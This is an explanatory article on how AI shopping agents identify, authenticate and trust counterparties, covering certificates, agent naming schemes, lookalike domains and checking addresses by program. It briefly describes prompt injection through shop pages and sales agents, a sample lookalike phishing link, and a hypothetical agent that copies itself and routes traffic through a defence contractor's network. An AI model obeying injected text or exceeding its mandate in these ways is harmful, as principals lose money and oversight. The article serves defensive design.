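# How AI agents should identify and trust the parties they transact with

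## What an agent needs to know about a counterparty

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as browsing the web, writing emails, filling in forms and making payments. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The other party to a transaction, whether a person, a company or another agent, is its counterparty. People name their counterparties loosely ("our usual glove supplier"), but a payment needs an exact destination. The agent therefore has to work out which particular party the name refers to, while other people stand to profit from a mistake. Most of the tools for doing this, such as domain names, certificates and ratings, are older than AI agents and were designed for human users or conventional software.

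### One purchase, step by step

The office manager of a dental practice types an instruction to the practice's agent: reorder gloves from Northfield Supplies, same as last time. (Northfield is an invented wholesaler.)

The agent starts with a name and needs an address. A web search turns up Northfield Supplies, a dental wholesaler at northfieldsupplies.example. It also turns up Northfield Supply, a hardware shop two hundred miles away, and a marketplace seller trading as "Northfield Supplies Official". These are all display names, which parties choose for themselves and other parties may also use. The agent needs an identifier, which the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a data object that belongs to one entity, and never another, within a given context. A resolver is the part of a system that finds the identifier or address for a name. Here it has to determine which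 party the office manager meant.

Next the agent connects to the address it has chosen. Now it matters whether the machine that answers is really Northfield's.

The agent reads the site and finds prices, delivery times and a chat window, where a sales agent introduces itself as Northfield's ordering assistant. It may be Northfield's own. It may equally belong to a distributor, or to a software firm that runs shops for hundreds of wholesalers, so the buyer has to ask whom it acts for. Then the two agree terms. The assistant offers 20% off in return for a twelve-month standing order, and somebody should ask whether it may bind Northfield to that price. (Somebody should also ask whether "reorder gloves" allowed the practice's agent to sign up for a year.)

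Finally the agent pays, by card or by transfer to a bank account shown on the page. Even if the money reaches Northfield, the practice is relying on Northfield to be honest and send the gloves it ordered.

### Identification, authentication, authorisation, trustworthiness

Identification means determining which party the principal means, and authentication means checking that the agent is dealing with that party. Authorisation covers whom a party acts for and what it may do for them. Trustworthiness is whether it will keep its word. People combine these questions in everyday speech ("is this site legit?"), which helps fraudsters because a good answer to one question feels like a good answer to the others.

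An agent can get one of these right and still get another wrong. If it takes Northfield's address from an invoice the practice has already paid, identification is sound, but authentication fails if an attacker on the network redirects the connection to a copy of the site. If the connection is genuine, authentication succeeds, but the sales assistant may still promise a year of gloves at half price when nobody at Northfield authorised it to do so. Even if the sales director, who is authorised to set prices, agrees to half price, he or she may take the money in advance and ship nothing.

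Later checks don't correct an agent's mistake in choosing its counterparty. An agent that wrongly settles on the hardware shop can still pay the wrong business after authenticating the shop and dealing with an authorised, honest employee.

Authentication, as NIST defines it, proves only that someone possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that belongs to a particular account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, notes that a system can therefore authenticate a key or an account without establishing whether the intended agent took the action, or for which principal. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an identity credential establishes who is acting and with what delegated authority, but a claim that the agent is reliable needs separate evidence. Industry slogans tend to leave out reliability.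 The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, wants agents to carry credentials that combine "who", "whose money" and "can pay", but a dishonest party with a funded account could meet all three requirements.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Authentication over a network usually uses pairs of keys. A key is, roughly, a very large number. A party generates a matching pair, keeps the private key secret, and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so the public key can serve as an identifier for whoever holds the private key.

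A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. NIST notes that signatures do not keep a message confidential or protect against replay, in which an attacker resends an old signed message. To prevent replay, the agent's software usually sends a fresh random number and requires the other side to sign something that includes it.

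The agent still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a document that ties an identifier to a public key, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose keys they accept. NIST calls such a key a trust anchor, which software trusts because someone built it in or installed it securely, without another party vouching for it. When the practice's agent connects to northfieldsupplies.example, its browser checks that the certificate covers that address, that the signatures lead back to a trust anchor, and that the server holds the private key. The agent then has good evidence that it is talking to whoever controls northfieldsupplies.example, but no evidence about the gloves or about whether the office manager meant that address.

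### Four adversaries

*AgentDID* (2026) proposes a way for agents to authenticate one another. Its threat model centres on forgery, where an adversary builds a fake agent that claims a legitimate identity or poses as an existing agent during a check. It also covers replayed credentials and agents that misreport their own condition. The list is sensible for designing a protocol, but a buyer also faces risks from parties that don't forge anything.

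The impostor forges a copy of Northfield's site or an email in Northfield's name, but doesn't have Northfield's keys. Authentication defeats the impostor as long as the agent already has the right identifier to check against. The impostor's best move is therefore to steer the agent away from the check, for instance by supplying its own link.

A party with a confusingly similar name doesn't need to misdirect anyone. It registers its own address, obtains its own certificate and authenticates as itself, so every cryptographic check passes even though it is the wrong party. It may also be honest. The hardware shop has done nothing wrong, but the practice will still have trouble getting its money back quickly.

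The third adversary is a thief who has taken over the real Northfield, say by stealing its web administrator's password. The address is right, the certificate is valid, and the years of good service are real. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, reports that many agents carry static API keys or bearer tokens, which let anyone with a copy use a service, and that these often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. A sales agent gives attackers another way in. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that they can manipulate an agent's standing instructions through prompt injection, which means planting text that the model reads and treats as a command. The underlying model stays the same, and the credentials may too. A buyer may notice a change in conduct, such as a new bank account, which it can then confirm through a separate channel.

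The last case is a correctly identified seller that cheats, such as the real Northfield, run by its real owners, selling gloves that split. No identity check can catch this. Otsuka and colleagues say a credential that verifies what an AI agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can give different outputs on the same input. The point predates AI agents and applies equally to human wholesalers.

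Identity still helps against a cheat, but only afterwards, by establishing whom the practice can sue or refuse to deal with again. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identity to mean the tie between an AI system's action and some human principal, and compares it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. It argues that without this tie, the law cannot hold the responsible people to account. A seller who can freely switch identities therefore has much less to fear from cheating.

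### What changes when the customer is an agent

A person shopping online can tell the browser's address bar, the shop's page and their own shopping list apart. A language model typically receives its principal's instruction, the text of the page and the sales agent's replies as one sequence of text. A line on the page such as "Northfield has changed banks, please update your records" therefore reaches the model in much the same form as the office manager's order. To guard against this, an agent should treat material according to its source. Untrusted data is text that an agent may read and use to pick a glove size, for example, but must not use to decide identity, permission or payment. An authoritative signal is evidence that an agent may use to establish who a counterparty is, because an impostor cannot easily produce it. A shop's account of itself is untrusted data even when every word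 is true. An agent card, the file in which an agent publishes its name, skills and address, is also untrusted data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that such a card "advertises capability".

Agents also act fast, so one wrong entry for "Northfield" could misdirect a month of orders before anyone reads a statement. The Decentralized Identity Foundation expects agents without cryptographic proof of identity to meet the same frauds as people do, at machine speed and scale. Requiring a person to approve each step would slow agents down, but NIST warns against relying on this too heavily, because people who see too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Attackers already exploit the same habit by flooding users with login prompts. This is a reason to save approval requests for rare events, such as a first payment to a new party.

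Someone who has bought from Northfield for six years will notice that the site looks odd or that the saved password has not filled itself in. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents can lack persistent memory between interactions by default. Such an agent cannot compare the site with what it saw on earlier orders unless the practice keeps records that it can consult.

The counterparty may be an agent too, and agents are easy to copy. One configuration can run as thousands of instances at once. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network. An AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised the routing, but nobody claims it afterwards. A glove buyer can mostly ignore which copy it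 is dealing with, but it needs to know which firm is responsible for that copy. Current practice makes this harder. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which show at most that the caller is one of those with access to the key.

Sources disagree about how much of this requires new systems. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems made for humans have broken down now that agents use them, and that their replacement needs to be designed from first principles. NIST regards credential sharing, long-lived keys and excessive permissions as old problems, and would build on existing standards. NIST seems closer to the truth about the glove order, since a web address and its certificate work the same way whether the buyer is a person or an agent. Otsuka and colleagues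 have a better case when Northfield's assistant passes the order to a second agent at another company, because as of April 2026 they had found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegation with several links.

Much of the new work also focuses on how merchants can identify agents. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the agent as the party to be identified. The practice's agent, by contrast, needs to identify the merchant.

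### How far agents already buy and pay

Personal agents that shop across the open web became a mass-market product only in the autumn of 2026. In September, Meta introduced its assistant Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, which can make purchases through accounts the user connects. At first Dots required a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December OpenAI opened it to subscribers paying $20 and extended it to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

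Orders placed by AI agents are growing very fast, but their total value is tiny. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, put agents' orders between 26 and 30 November at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days of 2025.

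Shoppers are more willing to take advice from AI than to let it buy for them. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a retail federation's finding that 59% of consumers planned to use AI to support their shopping that weekend, while *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. A Visa test gives some basis for their caution. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The reported failures were mostly due to agents misreading preferences or not asking questions, so the test doesn't show how well the same agents would deal with a fake shop.

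Requirements for human approval are also loosening. When Stripe launched its wallet for agents in spring 2026, a person had to review every spending request before the agent received a one-time card or payment token, though Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* already announced plans for spending limits and purchases without further approval. OpenAI's Wallet, which Wahba dates to November, lets agents complete a payment within limits the customer sets. Card networks have moved more cautiously in Europe. Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce* describes live but controlled transactions by Mastercard and several banks, authenticated with passkeys (sign-in keys stored on a user's device).

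The share of agent orders placed through stores' own web pages also rose, from 15% of those Forter saw in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. The other 20% that week went through commerce protocols, in which the store gives the agent direct access to its checkout. Muse, which shops through store pages, placed 53% of that week's agent orders. An agent that shops through web pages has to pick out its supplier by the same names, logos and descriptions that a human visitor sees, which anyone with a website can copy.

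## What names can and cannot guarantee

Anyone can write "Northfield Supplies" at the top of a web page, so an agent that relies on the name alone may pay the wrong party. One remedy is a naming system that gives each name a single owner and lets software look that owner up. The internet already has several, and since 2025 engineers have proposed many more for AI agents. They all face a trade-off that the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn described in *Names* (2001), a draft essay.

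### Zooko's triangle

Wilcox-O'Hearn wanted three things from a naming system. People should be able to use the names, which in practice means reading and remembering them. The system should be distributed (later writers usually say decentralised), so that no central authority can control it. It should be secure, meaning that an attacker cannot force a lookup to return an incorrect value. A value can be incorrect only if there is a policy, the same for everyone, about who owns which name.

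Suppose a naming system pairs each supplier's name with its public key, and an agent receives one of these pairs from a computer it has no reason to trust. If the name is a hash of the key, the agent can check the pair without help. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same string. The agent hashes the key it received and checks that the result matches the name. Wilcox-O'Hearn calls such a pair self-authenticating, and the term in many later designs is self-certifying.

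Names derived from cryptographic keys look like gibberish, and people cannot memorise them. A readable name such as "northfield" has no mathematical connection with any key, so somebody has to declare which key belongs to it. If everybody must accept one party's declarations, the system has a central authority. If anyone may make declarations, an attacker can too. Zooko's triangle, as people now call it, is the conjecture that one kind of name can be any two of memorable, secure and free of a central authority, but not all three. Wilcox-O'Hearn admitted he had no proof and invited readers to publish a counterexample that began by stating its ownership policy.

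The essay also suggests a workaround, in which software on the user's device stores the gibberish and shows a private, readable name in its place. This is the idea behind petnames. The private name means nothing to anyone else, so there is no use in reading it out over the phone or printing it on a billboard.

### Where existing names fall

Domain names are readable, and a lookup normally returns what the owner published, but the system is a hierarchy. ICANN coordinates the top level, registries run endings such as .com, and registrars sell names to the public. Finch (2012) objects that such a system cannot count as secure because a central authority can withdraw a name or reassign it, which in effect attacks the link between the name and its owner. Under Wilcox-O'Hearn's definition, whether the system is secure depends on its policy. If the rules allow a court to transfer a domain, then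 a lookup that returns the new owner's address is correct. A buyer may even welcome the transfer if the previous owner was an impostor.

Tor, a network that hides the locations of its users and servers, gives up readable addresses instead. A Tor address is 56 characters followed by .onion. The characters encode the server's public key, so no registry has to vouch for the address.

The position of a decentralised identifier (DID) in the triangle depends on its method. The web standards body W3C defined the format, did:method:identifier, and each method sets its own rules. Under did:key, the identifier is an encoded public key, like a Tor address. Under did:web, it is a domain name, so its owner depends on the same registries and registrars as any website owner.

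Namecoin, which dates from April 2011, comes close to the counterexample that Wilcox-O'Hearn had asked for. It adapts Bitcoin's blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. A user pays a small fee to record a name and a value, such as northfield.bit and a network address. The name goes to the first person who registers it, and only the holder of that owner's private key can then change the value. The name lapses after 36,000 blocks (about 250 days) unless the owner renews it. The names are readable, and no central authority controls them. An attacker without the owner's key would need a software flaw or enough computing power to rewrite the ledger.

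In 2013 a developer found a software bug that let people alter names they did not own, though its only known use was a demonstration. Ordinary browsers do not look up .bit names, so users needed special software or an intermediary. One such intermediary was OpenNIC, an alternative to the official domain name system, but it dropped .bit in 2019. By 2015 people had registered about 120,000 names, of which only 28 were in use. Many of the others were presumably registered as speculation.

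The bigger difficulty for a buyer is that names are first come, first served. If a stranger registers northfield.bit before the wholesaler does, the stranger is the rightful owner under the system's only policy, and every lookup will correctly return the stranger's address. The ledger doesn't record which business customers have in mind. The real Northfield has nobody to appeal to, because no authority can take a name from its owner, even if the owner is a squatter. Registrars mostly sell domain names first come, first served too, but a trademark holder can at least open a dispute.

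### Agent names that contain a domain

Several designs for agents rely on the domain name system (DNS) to determine who owns a readable name. DNS is the worldwide directory that turns domain names into network addresses and other records.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) came out of the domain company GoDaddy. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) outlined a registry with certificates and DNS-like names. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) simplified the name to a fixed prefix, a version number and a domain. Northfield's sales assistant, for example, might be named ans://v1.0.0.sales.northfieldsupplies.example. Northfield controls the domain, so it picks the name and then applies to a registration authority. The authority asks Northfield to prove that control by publishing a particular value in its DNS records or on its web server. The authority then obtains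 or accepts an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and gets a separate identity certificate for the full name, including the version, from a private certificate authority. Finally, it sends the registration to a public log.

The log's operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without being detected. The operator's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains, which the operator signs and publishes. If the operator altered an old entry, the recomputed value would no longer match the published one. To check that an entry belongs to a log of n entries, a buyer needs about log₂ n other hashes. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or less than a kilobyte.

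A buyer's agent that knows the domain looks up a DNS record labelled _ans, which gives the version, the communication protocol, and usually the address of the file that describes the agent. Another record points to the log entry. The buyer then decides how much to check. In Courtney and colleagues' terms, bronze means checking only the web certificate, silver means also comparing it with a fingerprint in signed DNS records, and gold means checking the log as well. These tiers measure how thoroughly the buyer checks, so a fraudster who has registered their own domain can pass at gold.

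Relying on ANS means trusting the domain's registrar and registry, the certificate authorities, the registration authority and the log's operator. One company may run both the registration authority and the log, and it could then forge entries without an independent check. Courtney and colleagues propose also publishing the log's final value on an outside ledger. The version number proves to a buyer what Northfield declared, but not what code its server is running. Every registration also includes a display name of up to 64 characters, which is not part of the identifier, and none of the listed activation checks covers it.

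*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) addresses a different problem: when a company moves an agent to another server, the agent's web address changes and every reference to it breaks. The paper's agent:// names contain a domain, a path that describes what the agent does, and a unique serial number, as in agent://northfieldsupplies.example/sales/gloves/ followed by the number. Northfield assigns the name and signs a time-limited statement that the agent may do what the path describes. It publishes the public key for checking the statement at a fixed address on its website.

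To find the agent, a buyer's software hashes the domain and path together and sends the result to a distributed hash table, a directory spread over many computers. The directory returns matching records, each with the agent's current network addresses and the signed statement. Dishonest operators of these computers can hide Northfield's agent, but they cannot impersonate it because they lack Northfield's signing key. Rodriguez classes the scheme as decentralised, which is true of the directory, but the names still depend on the domain. That makes the domain a single point of failure, since whoever takes it over can publish new keys there.

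Rodriguez simulated 10,000 registrations and 1,000 queries, and the index returned exactly the right records. That result checks the program's logic, as Rodriguez points out, and is not evidence that any registered agent is online or competent. The number of matches is more informative for a buyer. A query for an exact path returned 39 agents on average, and one that included more specialised agents returned 128. A buyer searching by skill may therefore have to choose among dozens of agents, even within one organisation.

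### Names from registries and names from keys

*NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (2025), part of the NANDA project for an internet-wide index of agents, arranges names in a tree and assigns each branch to a name server. The company behind an agent, the company hosting it, or a broker might own the server. An agent records its name with the server for its branch, and the organisations agree offline, at registration, whom to trust with each part of the tree. A name therefore gives outsiders no more assurance than the reputation of its name space.

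At the end of a lookup, the last server finds or creates a communication channel and gives its address to both agents. It can choose the channel to suit the requester's circumstances, such as location. This is efficient, but two buyers who look up the same name may legitimately receive different addresses, so they cannot detect tampering by comparing them. Rodriguez also objects that NANDA's names are informal handles such as @company:shop, with no published grammar or rules for spelling variants. Such rules would determine, for example, whether @Northfield:shop and @northfield:shop are the same party.

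Drake's (2026) *Agent Identity Registry System* copies the domain industry's structure more closely, with a governing authority, registries and registrars. A registry assigns each agent a permanent identifier, such as urn:aid:global:a7f3c2e9, and never gives it to another agent, even after the original agent is gone. This removes the risk of reassignment that worried Finch. Registrars sell readable handles as optional extras, and the governing authority settles disputes over them.

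With a key-based identifier, no registry has to assign anything. Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, have the agent's owner generate a key pair and calculate the identifier from the public key P:

identifier = context ‖ base32(RIPEMD-160(SHA-256(P)))

The sign ‖ joins two strings, and the context is a short prefix that records the type of key. The hash functions SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 together reduce the key to 160 bits, which base32 writes as 32 letters and digits. The company that runs the agent then publishes the identifier under its own domain, in a DNS text record with the public key, a name and a description. A buyer who looks up the identifier gets the key, hashes it, checks that the result matches the identifier, and asks the other side to prove that it holds the private key.

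A forger would have to find another key with the same 160-bit hash, which is computationally infeasible. Matching only the first four characters takes about 32⁴ attempts, or roughly a million, which a laptop can make in minutes. Ordinary code should therefore compare the whole string, because a person or a language model may check only the beginning.

Key-based identifiers also make it awkward to change keys. An owner who loses a key or suspects it was stolen must adopt a new key, and therefore a new identifier, and then persuade customers to switch to it. The company's domain can direct customers to the new identifier, but then they are relying on the domain. Duda and colleagues still accept a large role for domains. They argue that a hash can show who an agent is, but that people and organisations decide whether to believe it by looking at names they recognise. This describes buyers' behaviour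 fairly, but fraudsters can exploit that behaviour by using lookalike names.

### Does the AGNTCY directory escape the triangle?

AGNTCY is an open-source project, started at Cisco, that helps agents from different makers find and message one another. A publisher describes an agent's skills in a signed record, which AGNTCY's directory stores under a hash of the record's contents. A distributed hash table helps buyers find records that match the skills they want. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) claims that this design achieves all three properties in Zooko's triangle, arguing that the distributed table makes the naming decentralised, hashes and signatures make it secure, and the searchable attributes make it readable.

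The practice's glove order shows where the claim fails. A search for agents that sell dental gloves returns every record with that attribute, and an impostor can publish one too, with its own valid hash. The directory divides the three properties between two strings: readable attributes, which any number of parties may share, and a hash, which picks out one record but which nobody can read or remember. A signature shows which key or account signed the record, but not whether the signer is the Northfield that the office manager knows. The directory needs a rule about who owns the readable part before anyone can call a result incorrect, and Wilcox-O'Hearn asked for such a rule as the first step of any counterexample.

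The hash also changes whenever the publisher edits the record, even to correct a typo, so it identifies one version of the description and not the business described.

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), the project's own paper, presents the directory more modestly, as a foundation for discovery that complements separate work on naming. *TessIndex* (2026) shows the same division within a single address, which contains a readable agent name and a random 96-bit identifier. The naming service guarantees that the random part is unique, but a buyer who remembers only the readable part has the same problem the office manager started with.

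### What is in use in late 2026

None of the agent naming systems is a finished standard yet. ANS has the most visible backing. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that it became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026 with eleven supporters, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) reports early use on industry platforms, including support in AGNTCY's directory. The directory's support matters for the triangle because it lets a directory of skills use domain names as its unique readable names. The Agent Name Service home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the specifications as drafts under active development. CircleID also reports that a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found only mock cryptography in the reference software.

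DNS-AID, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in May, requires less of its users. A company publishes its agents in DNS under names such as _chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* explains that DNS-AID needs only existing record types, so it works on any DNS server that supports them and can sign records. In a rival system called DNSid, the owner publishes one signed record under the agent's domain. Known, the company behind DNSid, was still appointing advisers in December to broaden adoption, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*.

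The other designs are further from use. Rodriguez tested the agent:// directory only in a single computer's memory, and the identifiers of Duda and colleagues appear in a first draft from June. The prefix agent:// also has no single meaning. *The agent URI Scheme and Verifiable Agent Identity* (Narvaneni and Ravi, 2026) and *The 'agent' Uniform Resource Identifier (URI) Scheme and Cryptographic Attestation Protocol* (Kanojia, 2026) both define it differently from Rodriguez. The IETF, which sets many internet standards, held a special session on agent discovery in July. It had not formed a working group by September, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German survey of the proposals. An agent that buys gloves this December will very probably deal with ordinary domain names.

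Commercial interest may partly explain why so many proposals build on domains. GoDaddy sells domain names, and Identity Digital, where DNSid originated, runs registries for them. The technical case is also good, since DNS already works everywhere and has rules about ownership.

### Resolving a name and choosing one

All these systems can find the key or address that goes with a name, but somebody or something must first turn the office manager's words into that name. In the framework of Duda and colleagues, a broker's index of agents suggests candidates, and on the open web a search engine does. Whoever controls the list of candidates can send a buyer to the wrong party without breaking any cryptography.

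Courtney and colleagues introduce ANS with a case of this kind. A company's payment agent is told to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a lookalike domain and obtained a valid certificate for it, and the payment agent cannot tell the difference. The minimum ANS registration would not stop the attacker, who controls the lookalike domain and can therefore also obtain the identity certificate and the log entry. An applicant may add stronger evidence, such as the organisation's code in a global register of legal entities or a certificate that names the organisation, but the basic registration does not require it. Such evidence would help a payment agent that already knew which organisation or code to expect.

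The practice's agent faces the same risk. If it takes the name northfield-supplies.example from an unexpected email, an ordinary DNS lookup will reliably lead it to whoever registered the hyphenated name.

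## Domain names, certificates and lookalikes

Whoever registered northfield-supplies.example can get a valid certificate for it within minutes, for free. The certificate helps only an agent that already knows the real supplier's domain has no hyphen.

### What happens when an agent opens an https address

When the agent opens the https address of northfieldsupplies.example, its software and the server first agree on fresh encryption keys. The server then sends its certificate, along with any others needed to link it to a trust anchor. The agent's software checks the signatures, the name and the dates. Certificates are public, so an impostor could send a copy of Northfield's. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key by signing a summary of the messages exchanged so far. If any check fails, the software should end the connection before the agent sends an order or a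 password.

The name must match exactly. A certificate for northfieldsupplies.example covers shop.northfieldsupplies.example only if it also lists that name or *.northfieldsupplies.example. The asterisk stands for a single label, such as "shop".

Before issuing an ordinary certificate, an authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, using the same kind of test that ANS uses for registrations. It doesn't check what the applicant sells or whether the name resembles someone else's. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, automated this process and issues certificates for free.

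Certificate authorities can also rely on false information when they check who controls a domain. In 2024 the security company watchTowr paid about $20 for a lapsed domain that had once hosted the official directory of .mobi registrations. Some certificate authorities were still looking up domain owners' email addresses there, and watchTowr showed that it could have obtained a certificate for microsoft.mobi. The industry has since banned looking up owners' email addresses this way for the check.

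A certificate shows who controlled a domain when the certificate was issued. Since March 2026, certificates from public certificate authorities may be valid for at most 200 days, and the limit is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. If Northfield forgot to renew its domain and a stranger bought it, the stranger could get a new certificate immediately, while Northfield's old one might remain valid for months.

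A valid certificate is evidence that whoever runs a site controls its exact domain name, but not that they are honest. With a plain http address, the agent lacks even the evidence of control, because the server presents no certificate.

### Certificates that name a company

In 2007 certificate authorities and browser makers agreed on rules for extended validation (EV) certificates. Before issuing one, the authority confirms from official records that the company exists and checks that the applicant is authorized to act for it. Browsers used to display the company's legal name in green beside the address because their makers expected customers to look for it.

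The payment company Stripe, Inc is incorporated in Delaware. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated another Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation (EV) certificate in its name for his own website. According to his write-up, *Extended Validation Is Broken*, the company cost $100, the certificate cost $77, and the work took less than an hour. Browsers then showed the same company name for both sites. Safari showed the name in place of the address, so its users had no visible way to tell the two sites apart.

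Carroll's company was real, so he had not deceived the authority. Legal names are unique only within one register, and each US state keeps its own. An EV certificate also contains the place of incorporation and the company's registration number, which together identify one company. A program that compared only names would have accepted either Stripe, but one that already had Northfield's registration number on file could check it against the number in the certificate.

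Apple dropped the green company name from Safari in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar in 2019. Google's researchers had found in a field trial that people behaved much the same without it. Certificate authorities still sell EV certificates, and software can still read the company details in them. But many honest sites don't have one, so an agent can't infer much from its absence.

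### Kinds of lookalike

In the address shop.northfieldsupplies.example/gloves, the only part that someone had to register is northfieldsupplies.example, the registrable domain. Its owner can put any words before it as subdomains and any words after it as a path. A forger can therefore either register a name that resembles Northfield's or register an unrelated name and put Northfield's name in the subdomain or path.

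The oldest trick is typosquatting, which uses a misspelling such as northfeildsupplies.example. A forger can also swap in a similar character, such as the digit 1 for the letter l, or the Cyrillic о for the Latin o, which look identical in most typefaces. Combosquatting adds a plausible word, as in northfieldsupplies-orders.example. Or the forger can keep the company's exact name and change the ending, as in northfieldsupplies.test.

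A domain's owner can choose the text that comes before and after it in an address, so whoever registered orders-desk.test controls both northfieldsupplies.example.orders-desk.test and orders-desk.test/northfieldsupplies.example. Some forgers don't register a domain and instead put their page on a shared platform. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo hosted on Google's free website service, at an address beginning with sites.google.com.

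Lapsed domains are the hardest case because somebody else now owns the exact address Northfield used for years, rather than a lookalike. That address may still appear on old invoices and in the practice's own records.

Some genuine addresses look fake. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, give the example of google-web.com, which Google owns. Companies buy such names to keep them from forgers and register new ones for products and campaigns. An agent that refuses every address that looks like an imitation will refuse some genuine ones.

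### How common they are

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) is the most recent large count. It covers 1.52 million domains that VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many security scanners, first saw between January and May 2026 and that at least five scanners flagged. The study classed 1.36 million as created by attackers and the rest as legitimate sites that attackers had taken over. Of the attacker-created domains, 114,034 (8.4%) contained the name of a popular brand, most often WhatsApp (19,511).

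The 8.4% figure could be too high or too low. Logitech came second with 5,900 domains, but the program searched for "logi", which also occurs in "login". The search also missed misspelled names because it looked for exact spellings, and it missed brand names in subdomains and paths because the data covers only registered domains. It used only names from the 10,000 most popular sites, so it would not have found a forger imitating a regional glove wholesaler.

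Most phishing sites probably imitate a company on the page but not in the address, so an address that resembles no known company deserves no extra trust. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) tested how well language models identify the brand a phishing site is imitating. The model that did best with addresses, a version of Gemini, identified the brand in 29.46% of cases from the address alone and in 71.68% from the page's HTML.

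A domain's age is limited evidence of whether it is legitimate. Forgers go through domains quickly, and in Mashood and Nabeel's data, scanners caught 29.9% of the attackers' domains within a week of registration. But the median age when caught was 60 days, so refusing every domain younger than two months would still have let half of them through. The true share may be higher, because they classed any domain at least three years old as a legitimate site that attackers had taken over. That would include a lapsed domain bought at auction with its old registration date intact.

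### Checking an address by program

Suppose the practice receives an email with this link:

`https://northfieldsupplies.example@xn--nrthfieldsupplies-zco.example/pay`

The agent's records give northfieldsupplies.example as the wholesaler's domain, and the agent's software has to decide whether the link leads there.

The program first parses the address by the same rules as the browser. Everything between the two slashes and the @ sign, including the first northfieldsupplies.example, is a username, which most websites ignore. The host is the part after the @ sign. Its prefix xn-- marks an encoding called Punycode, which DNS uses for characters outside the basic Latin alphabet. Decoded, the host reads "nоrthfieldsupplies.example", with a Cyrillic о as its second letter. This step exposes usernames, encoded characters and bare network addresses, but it doesn't determine who owns the domain.

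Next the program extracts the registrable domain using the Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain and browsers use. The list records endings under which many different owners register names, such as co.uk. The program finds the longest listed ending that matches and adds the label before it, so shop.example.co.uk gives example.co.uk. Taking only the last two labels would give co.uk, which thousands of businesses share. The list also includes platforms such as github.io, where each customer has a subdomain, so a program with an outdated copy may treat two customers of a platform as one owner. The list can't separate customers of sites.google.com, because their pages differ only in the path. For the fake Wells Fargo page, the program correctly reports google.com.

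The program then compares the result with the domain on file, character by character. In the example they differ, so the agent should not pay. A password manager makes much the same comparison before it fills in a login. This test rejects every lookalike in the table below without needing a list of tricks. It fails if the domain on file is wrong or has changed hands, or if a thief controls the site. It also rejects Northfield's own second domain until somebody adds it to the records.

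For payments and passwords, comparing the whole host name is safer than comparing only the registrable domain, because companies sometimes leave old subdomains pointing at rented servers that others can take over. The program should also require https, and repeat the host name check after every redirect and on the address where a form sends its data.

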